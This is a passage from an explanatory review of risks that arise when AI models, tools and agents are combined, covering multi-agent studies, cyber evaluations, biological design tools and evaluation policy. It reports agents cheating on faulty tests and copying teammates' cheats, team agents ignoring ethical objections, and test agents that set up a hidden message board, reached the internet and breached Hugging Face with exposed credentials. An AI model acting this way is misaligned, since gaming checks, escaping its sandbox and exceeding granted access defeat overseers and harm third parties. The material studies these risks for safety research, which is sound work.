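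Xie and colleagues express the risk of such a sequence as *r* = *a* × *q*, where *a* is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and *q* is the probability that it then reaches a harmful result. If an agent follows a sequence half the time and causes harm in 60% of those cases, the risk is 30%. Refusing to begin reduces *a*, while a check just before the final action reduces *q*.

Wang and colleagues' scan estimates how many pairs make a harmful sequence possible, but it doesn't estimate *a* or *q*. Multiplying their 4% by the 33.6% from the lookup test would not give the share of skill pairs that lead to harm, because Xie and colleagues designed every case to contain a workable route to harm in a simulated environment, while the ClawHub pairs were simply those available in the registry. Finding the real rate would require running a random sample of those pairs on ordinary tasks.

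### Teams that lose sight of a limit

Copies of one model can also behave differently as a team, even if each copy follows its developer's rules when it works alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were requests for business advice based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and the bank in the original case had discriminated in its lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

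Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the business advice, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles. Human raters, who didn't know which system had written each proposal, gave single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, and refusals counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

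Two patterns in the records of the teams' work may explain the difference. Agents with a narrow job, such as preparing financial projections, tended to do that job without considering whether the whole plan was acceptable. Other agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. On the news task, single agents usually added fixed rules to filter out misinformation, while most teams relied on a language model with no such rules.

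Teams also tried a wider range of methods on the sepsis task, which may have made them more capable as well as less careful. Their cheapest policies missed the most cases. A team can save money by ignoring a limit, so a higher business score doesn't necessarily mean greater ability.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, because single agents and teams improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. Teams therefore aren't always less careful than their members, but a good result for one agent isn't enough to show that a team will follow the same rules.

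### Cheating that spreads between agents

A team can also spread bad behaviour that its members rarely show alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by making it return the wrong answer the test expected.

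When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates submitted in the previous round and a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when there was no earlier work to read, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record did. Measuring the effect of a teammate's cheat fairly therefore requires including that sentence both with and without the cheat. In an experiment that did so, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for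 GPT-4.1.

The agents' access didn't change, since they had the same five tools alone and in a team. There is some evidence that a teammate's code taught them a method. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But their willingness to cheat also changed. Agents copied the same cheat 96% of the time when the record showed that it had been accepted, and 68% of the time when the record had an added line about an audit reversing that decision.

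A rejected cheat could still do harm. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted by the system.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the work had an acceptance label. Where honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

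Agents didn't always keep cheating on later problems. When agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

The results show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone could have measured a cheating rate of 7% and then released it into teams where nearly every agent cheated after seeing one example of cheating that was accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a faulty programming test is far less serious than causing severe harm.

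They would need to do this for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

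## Combinations in cyber operations and biology

Outside controlled experiments, evidence about combinations comes from security incidents, simulated networks and biology benchmarks. In most documented cyber cases, a strong model used tools that programmers already had, and the largest recent jump in results came with a better model. In biology, a language model connected to a protein design program or a laboratory robot can do things that neither can do alone, but trained people could already do them. Few studies in either field tested the components separately, so it is often unclear how much the combination added.

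A useful baseline for judging a combined system is its language model with ordinary tools, such as a command line, web search and public software, because almost any attacker would connect those. The model alone is less useful as a baseline because it produces only text and can't break into a computer or mix two liquids, so by that standard every AI agent has capabilities that its components lack. If an elaborate system does no better than the model with ordinary tools, testers can find the danger by giving the model those tools and enough time, but if it does much better, they would have to know about the particular combination to find it.

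### Big Sleep and the 2025 espionage campaign

Google's Big Sleep found its security flaw in 2024 with a code browser, which finds related passages in a large program, and a debugger, which shows what a program does as it runs. Programmers had used both tools for decades. The new parts were the model and the scaffold that connected it to the tools. The model could guess from the code where a flaw might be, test the guess and try again, which none of the components could do alone. A human security researcher could do the same with those two tools, so Big Sleep automated an existing skill.

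GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly on benchmark problems when it used the scaffold from Naptime, the Google project that preceded Big Sleep. This is the closest thing to a test of how much the individual parts contribute, but it used a different model and benchmark problems, so it doesn't show how much Big Sleep's discovery depended on its tools. Goemans and colleagues cite several outside groups that have built language-model systems to help find security flaws, so the approach doesn't require a large AI company.

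In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage. Goemans and colleagues use this case to argue that scaffolds become more valuable as models improve. They accept that simple additions, such as standard tools and prompts, bring diminishing returns, but they expect complex systems with many tools to bring increasing returns when the model is very capable.

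The campaign shows that a well-resourced group thought the scaffold was worth building, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain. The scaffold might have let Claude Code do something it otherwise couldn't, or it might have let a few people run more operations at once. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare Claude Code's performance with and without the scaffold, using the same hacking tools.

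### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many more components. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate or to reach the internet.

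According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents improvised a message board inside a service that supplied them with software packages. Agents in earlier training runs had started leaving notes there in May. OpenAI restricted the service in early July, but within days agents found another way to post. On 9 July, an agent used flaws in the service to reach the internet. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

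Over the following three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code inside the company's dataset service and download four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The agents were looking for solutions to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruders took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. According to CSIS, Hugging Face later used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

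Many of the parts already existed. The package service was standard software, the credentials were public, and at one point an agent combined two ordinary web services in a way neither provider intended. The agents added attack code and the message board, and found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI warns that agents can join flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that a company would miss if it assessed each weakness separately. In the formal model, these routes depend on rules with several inputs.

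It is less clear that the group of agents could do something its strongest member couldn't. A single agent running the research model carried out the main chain of the attack on Hugging Face, and two agents had gained control of their test machines independently of each other. But the message board clearly spread access. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board to read protected data, and another repeated an attack that a research-model agent had already carried out. The board may therefore have helped the weaker model most, but measuring its contribution would require running the same agents on the same tasks without it.

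The test itself also affected how the agents behaved. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. A large budget is a standard way to elicit a model's best performance, but here it also gave agents more time to look for a way around the rules.

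After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, adding the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. These additions were unlikely to reduce the model's hacking skill, so they probably made it less willing to attack. A reassuring test result for the commercial version could therefore fail to hold when someone runs the same model in a different scaffold.

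### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI's simulated networks give better evidence about how much an attack's success depends on the model, because several models have attempted the same attack. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. AISI reported that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

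Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

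| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were 78%, all twelve runs would succeed only about 5% of the time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

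The change from no successes to an unbroken run of them came with a new model. If AISI gave all three models similar tools and budgets, a better scaffold can't explain the change. Zero Energy is therefore the clearest case of a strong model doing something with ordinary tools that a weaker model couldn't.

The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen before on its simulated networks. This weakens any forecast that starts from a list of available components, because a model that can write a missing tool during an attack isn't limited to the components on the list.

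Conditions in the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model extra access at the start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. That access was a component of the attack, and a real intruder might have had to steal or buy it. Measuring how much the access helped would require runs without the error. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded.

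The security company Irregular tested single skills and complete attacks separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a complete attack, including recovery from failed steps, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-skill result counts any success and the 59% is an average, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can have nearly all the individual skills and still often fail to combine them. Neither model could solve Irregular's hardest challenges, which involve real software and hardware.

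### Language models that operate biological design tools

Biological AI has developed as two kinds of component, language models and specialised biological models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes how biosecurity researchers at first divided the risks between the two. Language models could give novices knowledge they lacked, while specialised models could help experts do things that were previously impossible. A language model that operates a specialised model could give a novice some of the expert's capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar possibility, with an example of narrow research systems joined into one workflow.

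Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested part of such a workflow in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. They note that earlier risk assessments had mostly examined language models and biological models separately. In their benchmark, an agent must redesign a viral protein on a computer, using two specialised models, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3, or interpreting their output. The benchmark has a planning task and eight steps, and 15 language models each attempted every task ten times. The researchers withheld the name of the virus and the properties that the agents had to change.

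Seven of the 15 models, all recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused everything. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, answered and was among the two best. Someone looking for a component that will cooperate may therefore do better with an older model than with the latest one. Eleven experts, who had no AI assistants, attempted three of the tasks under time limits:

| Average score (maximum 1) | Planning | Using the design tool | Choosing the best designs |
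|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The two models matched or beat the experts on most of these tasks, but no model was reliable across the whole workflow. Cai and colleagues estimate a model's chance of completing the workflow by multiplying its rates of perfect scores on the eight steps. Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly every time on four steps and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the others, so its estimate is 2.7%. Every other model had at least one step on which it never scored perfectly, so its estimate is zero.

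A user could also combine the language models by using the one with the highest success rate on each step. This raises the estimate to about 6.8%, two and a half times the result for Gemini alone. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only ten attempts per step. They may be too high because the benchmark supplied the correct answers to earlier steps, so a mistake on one step couldn't spoil the next. They may also be too low because a real user wouldn't need a perfect score every time and could go back to correct mistakes.

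ABLE doesn't fully separate what each component contributed, because the language models didn't repeat the steps without their tools. The tools may not always have been necessary, since GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, did best on a step that required knowledge of the protein while making little or no use of them. Cai and colleagues suspect that it was recalling training data.

In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied the connection between the components more directly by testing whether seven agents could choose the right tool and then operate it. When a question described only a function, such as designing a protein, many agents chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time. They did worse when they had to work out which function a realistic project needed.

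Agents were less reliable at operating the tools. In two case studies, they had to navigate a tool's code, prepare its inputs and run it. Most could do this sometimes but not consistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the request didn't reliably help, which suggests that a user's expertise wouldn't always fix the problem. Lee and colleagues scored how the agents carried out the work but didn't check whether the resulting proteins would function, so their results show how well a language model can operate a specialised tool, not what the two can achieve together.

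Developers sometimes withhold a biological tool to prevent misuse, but an agent may be able to rebuild it. *ReproBAIT* (2026) gave coding agents training data, a fixed budget and a limited description of a tool, with no internet access. The agents had substantial success with some tools but didn't clearly reproduce the most complex one. Some agents may have remembered published code rather than working out the design. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that restricting access to a tool will protect less if agents can recreate it from public information. For now, that concern applies mainly to simpler tools.

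### Scripts for a laboratory robot

A laboratory robot lets a model work with physical materials as well as text. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. In the computer-based part of the test, agents wrote programs for the robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine laboratory procedure. Human experts, given up to five hours, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1 in all ten attempts. The experts needed skill in both biology and programming, and they lost marks for errors in both.

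Liu and colleagues then ran the procedure on a real robot with programs written by o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. It succeeded in all three experiments, and DNA sequencing confirmed the results. The model couldn't have moved the liquids, and the robot couldn't have written its own program, so together they had a capability that neither had alone. But a trained technician could do the same work by hand. Three experiments are also a small sample, and a system that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about one time in 20.

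The combination also included a human assistant, who gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographed the robot's layout and told the model where the materials were. When a program failed to load, the assistant sent back the error message, and the model usually corrected the mistake in one attempt. This feedback probably explains why the model did better in the laboratory than in the computer simulation, where it didn't always check its own work. The assistant needed much less expertise than someone writing the program would have, but someone still had to supply the kit, prepare the robot and test the product.

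Another task in *ABC-Bench* concerned the checks that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. Models did worst on this task, which has no published method, although those that attempted it beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request, while several other models rarely or never refused. As in ABLE, the result depended as much on the available models' willingness to do the task as on their skill. The benchmark tests each task separately and doesn't cover every step between an idea and a harmful product, so high scores on all three tasks wouldn't show that an agent could complete the whole route.

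### Skill, materials and screening

Computers can't yet reliably predict which biological designs will work in living cells. In one of the most advanced demonstrations so far, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. CSIS reports that they made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 were viable. The result required both the models' designs and the laboratory testing that identified the few that worked.

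The success rate was a little over 5%. If each design independently had that chance of working, a laboratory would have to make and test about 55 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A software agent can make 55 attempts cheaply and see the results at once, but each attempt in biology uses synthesised DNA and skilled work. The project also required expert researchers, specially trained models and software to filter the designs, so it shows what AI can add to a strong laboratory rather than to a novice.

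Trials have found that AI models help novices write laboratory procedures, but not that they help novices carry them out. In one study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a 153-person laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a series of steps.

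Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which helped cause that gap. Many people would instead attribute it to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much current models would help. Better advice might still not be enough, since a novice also has to carry it out correctly. The trial is therefore evidence about the models of mid-2025 and doesn't establish a lasting limit on what people can do with AI.

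Access to materials is a separate barrier. Better advice from a model doesn't supply cells, equipment or DNA, although a laboratory or a state programme may already have them. Screening DNA orders is useful because it can block a necessary input whichever models and tools produced the design. However, Lee and colleagues cite research in which biological tools designed potentially dangerous proteins that got past screening, along with evidence that the tools still struggle to design proteins that both escape detection and work. The US health department introduced a screening framework in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later, according to CSIS.

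## What present evaluations cover and where they stop

Developers of the most capable AI models already test some combinations, because their dangerous capability evaluations usually give a model tools and a scaffold. Testing is less thorough for other developers' models and for components that appear after release. Researchers disagree about whether to respond with harder tests of the best models, tests of whole systems, or defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

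### What developers and governments have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The promise can therefore cover a model with its tools, but each company decides which combinations count.

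Anthropic's voluntary safety policy is an example of how such promises change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports and their review by outsiders. GovAI adds that company frameworks like this one helped form the basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a gap in the frameworks could carry over into law.

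Several frameworks compare what people can do with and without the model. OpenAI's criterion is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic's is whether it would "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon of mass destruction. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues found in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices for such evaluations, which makes their results hard to compare.

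The four kinds of coverage that matter most for combinations are at different stages:

| | Existing practice or requirement | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffolds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use them in dangerous capability evaluations | Use them in ordinary safety benchmarks too |
| Outside tools | OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra several tools in a protein design test | Include plug-in tools in all cyber evaluations |
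| Other developers' models | Anthropic and OpenAI have worked together on alignment tests | Test how models behave when they interact |
| Retesting | The EU's Code of Practice requires monitoring after release | Reassess released models whenever someone finds a better technique |

Model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, usually report tests of bias and truthfulness in which the model answers questions directly. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's evaluation guidance requires developers to repeat those tests with a scaffold.

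### How scaffolds change ordinary safety scores

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University measured what happens when evaluations are repeated. Gringras gave six leading models from February 2026 about 2,600 questions from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and the refusal of harmful and harmless requests.

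Each model answered the questions directly and with three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The second used another copy of the model to criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate model call, and combined the results. Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions than direct answering did.

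Much of that drop came from an accident of the splitting. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options, although the final call did. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions and counted the safe answers again:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
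|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of the missing options, because Gringras also added an instruction to take the options into account. The other 70 losses could have several causes.

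Gringras also asked 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, without splitting them. Scores were about 5 points higher on the open-ended versions for bias, 6 for misconceptions and 20 for sycophancy, but 9 points lower for general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the others, so some of the difference may come from the marking. Even so, changing the form of a question often moved the score more than adding ReAct or the critic, each of which changed the overall average by less than a point. Open-ended questions raised the safety scores while map-reduce lowered them, so losing the answer options partway through a task has a different effect from never having them.

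The averages are small, but they combine large effects in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 32.2% of answers, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 did so in 29.8%, up from 11.0%. Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. The critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answers were in the text.

A further experiment suggests that a scaffold's instructions can cause that kind of loss. Gringras compared scaffolds that made the same number of calls but differed in how forcefully they instructed the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most forceful version lowered accuracy by 22 points for Mistral and 2 for Opus, and models more often answered that they couldn't tell on questions where the text gave the answer.

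None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the scaffolds had no web access or other outside tools. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though scores still fell by 5.6 points with map-reduce when Opus was left out. The results are strong evidence that a safety score from direct questions may not hold inside a scaffold. They provide little evidence of how much a scaffold improves a model's skill at hacking or biology, and anyone who measures that will also need to check whether the scaffold has changed the task.

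### The case for testing the strongest model hard

One way to handle the large number of possible combinations is to test the strongest model so thoroughly that no combination could do much better than it did in testing. Evidence from cyber operations supports this approach, as GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on leading models don't extend what AI can do, because standard tools and prompts are already widespread.

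Developers also have advantages that most attackers lack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can use versions of a model without safety training, or train a model specifically to do something dangerous. A version that doesn't refuse shows what a model could contribute if someone bypassed its refusals. Testing such a version of Claude would probably have revealed the danger that Jones and colleagues found by pairing Claude with weaker models.

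Testing models individually is also practical, because only a few companies train the most capable models and each can test its own before release. Testing combinations takes much more work, since even 50 models form 1,225 pairs, not counting tools or scaffolds.

Evaluators lose much of their advantage over attackers if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then retrain the model too. Evaluators may also be unable to match a government with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that such a government might not bother using a model that is no better than its own staff, because it might gain little. That argument fails when a model exceeds human skill or makes attacks cheap enough to automate, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack on the AISI network cost $168.

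A thorough test of one model can also find a dangerous ability without showing whether safeguards will prevent its misuse. Developers often release capable models on the assumption that refusals will stop most misuse. To check that assumption, they need to know what happens when another model divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless.

### The case for testing systems and other available models

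Raman and colleagues argue that testing models individually can make the risk look too low, because many models operate alongside other models and systems. They want testers to try the improvements that others could reasonably be expected to make, such as adding plug-in tools and scaffolds for cyber capabilities, or further training on specialised texts for biological ones.

Since testers will still miss some combinations, Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. For example, if human expert performance would be intolerable in a model with public weights, the developer might set the limit halfway to that level. A margin can guard against combinations that nobody has identified. Its proper size depends on how much a new component can add, which varies enormously. The Naptime scaffold alone would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's performance past a halfway limit on one class of software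 flaws, while many other scaffolds have added nothing.

They also warn against judging a new model only by how much it adds to the risk from models already available. If each new model raises the total risk by 10% and every developer considers that acceptable, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. The problem is worse for models with public weights, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall downloaded copies.

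Raman and colleagues would keep the main responsibility for estimating catastrophic risks with the developers of the models. Goemans and colleagues would share it with companies that build on those models. Under their proposal, a company that sells a coding assistant much more capable than the model inside it would test the assistant and take some responsibility for its risks, and the model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. The difficulty with this approach is finding the few companies whose systems matter among the very many that build on the same models.

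Goemans and colleagues also propose that companies require an internal review before they release a new scaffold or let a model reason for much longer. These reviews can become a formality, and they do little about open models that anyone can modify. For agents, the proposals include limits on what they can access, identifiers that show who is responsible for them, and fixed rules for communicating with each other. These measures address problems like the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face breach.

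Cloud companies could also check their customers' identities or watch for unusual computing use. Goemans and colleagues think these measures would work best together, so that a sudden rise in computing would justify a closer look only if an automatic filter had also found signs of misuse. Privacy law and confidential contracts are obstacles to these measures, and an attack as cheap as GPT-6.2 Astra's may not look unusual on a cloud company's bill.

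Goemans and colleagues admit that some of these barriers may be impossible to overcome, and critics could fairly object that so many overlapping schemes would waste scarce expertise. They answer that institutions take time to build, and that governments would be unprepared if they waited for tests of individual models to fail.

### The case for defences outside models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that both approaches require too much of models. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they consider a model that writes a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline, with a request to click. Nothing in it is harmful, and the model never sees the page behind the link. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse many ordinary business emails.

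Disinformation works in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which accurate but misleading stories did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. In both examples, the harm depends on a component outside the model, so even perfect knowledge of the model wouldn't reveal the harm.

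Some researchers conclude that defences should mainly protect the places where attackers use a model's output. For example, email filters and lists of harmful websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The formal model of combinations partly supports this view, because the easiest component to remove from a minimal unsafe set may not be the AI model. The best component to remove is one that every dangerous route needs, as is nearly the case with synthetic DNA for some biological attacks.

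In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument to restrictions on releasing models. They expect open models to match the best closed ones within months, so restrictions can delay access only briefly. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, this means paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own systems. For biology, it means screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in those controls.

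The main precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such programs have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better than attackers did. But after a program finds a flaw, someone still has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack, which recent AI agents have begun to do. The precedent is therefore a better guide to flaw-finding than to complete attacks.

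Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites, and they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies, which they think the US government does badly. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* adds that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule favouring either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad range of defences, with resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected.

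Evaluations would still be needed even with defences outside models. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build complete attack systems, such as one that gathers personal information, writes a phishing email, takes over an account and hides the evidence. The purpose would be to warn defenders in time rather than to decide whether a model is safe.

### Foreseeing combinations and testing other people's parts

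Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can foresee dangerous combinations. In many of the documented cyber cases they could have, because a strong model with a command line and ordinary security software is an obvious thing to test. If most dangerous combinations are like that, thorough testing of the strongest model will find them. The Hugging Face breach suggests that some are harder to foresee, since OpenAI ran the test itself and still didn't anticipate that its agents would communicate. Goemans and colleagues expect such surprises to become more common as better models make more elaborate systems possible.

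Even when testers foresee a combination, they may not be able to test it properly. A developer can switch off the refusals in its own model but not in a competitor's. An outside researcher can pay to use both models, but usually only with safeguards on. Anyone can download and modify an open model. Classified data and unpublished software flaws are available only to the governments or companies that hold them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security agencies on tests that use such assets, but warn that results from one asset may not apply to others because each is so unusual.

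Developers may also have reasons not to look for dangers that come from combining components. If a test shows that a model gives a harmful answer, its developer can train it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have the opposite incentive when an attack uses only answers that look harmless, because they would have to admit a danger they couldn't prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor want independent groups to lead this work. Developers do sometimes disclose dangers, as when OpenAI decided to investigate Astra's hacking ability, publish the result and delay the release. But OpenAI could act on that danger because it was in its own model, and a developer has less reason to search for dangers that appear only in combination with someone else's model.

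It is also unclear who should act when a test finds such a danger. If an open model and a closed one are dangerous only together, changing either could in principle remove the danger. But nobody can recall the open model, so the burden falls on the closed model's developer, even if the closed model is the safer of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to a legal principle that assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For a combination, that might be a model developer, a cloud company or a DNA supplier, and choosing between them requires knowing how much each could reduce the danger by removing its part.

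## How to test combinations without testing all of them

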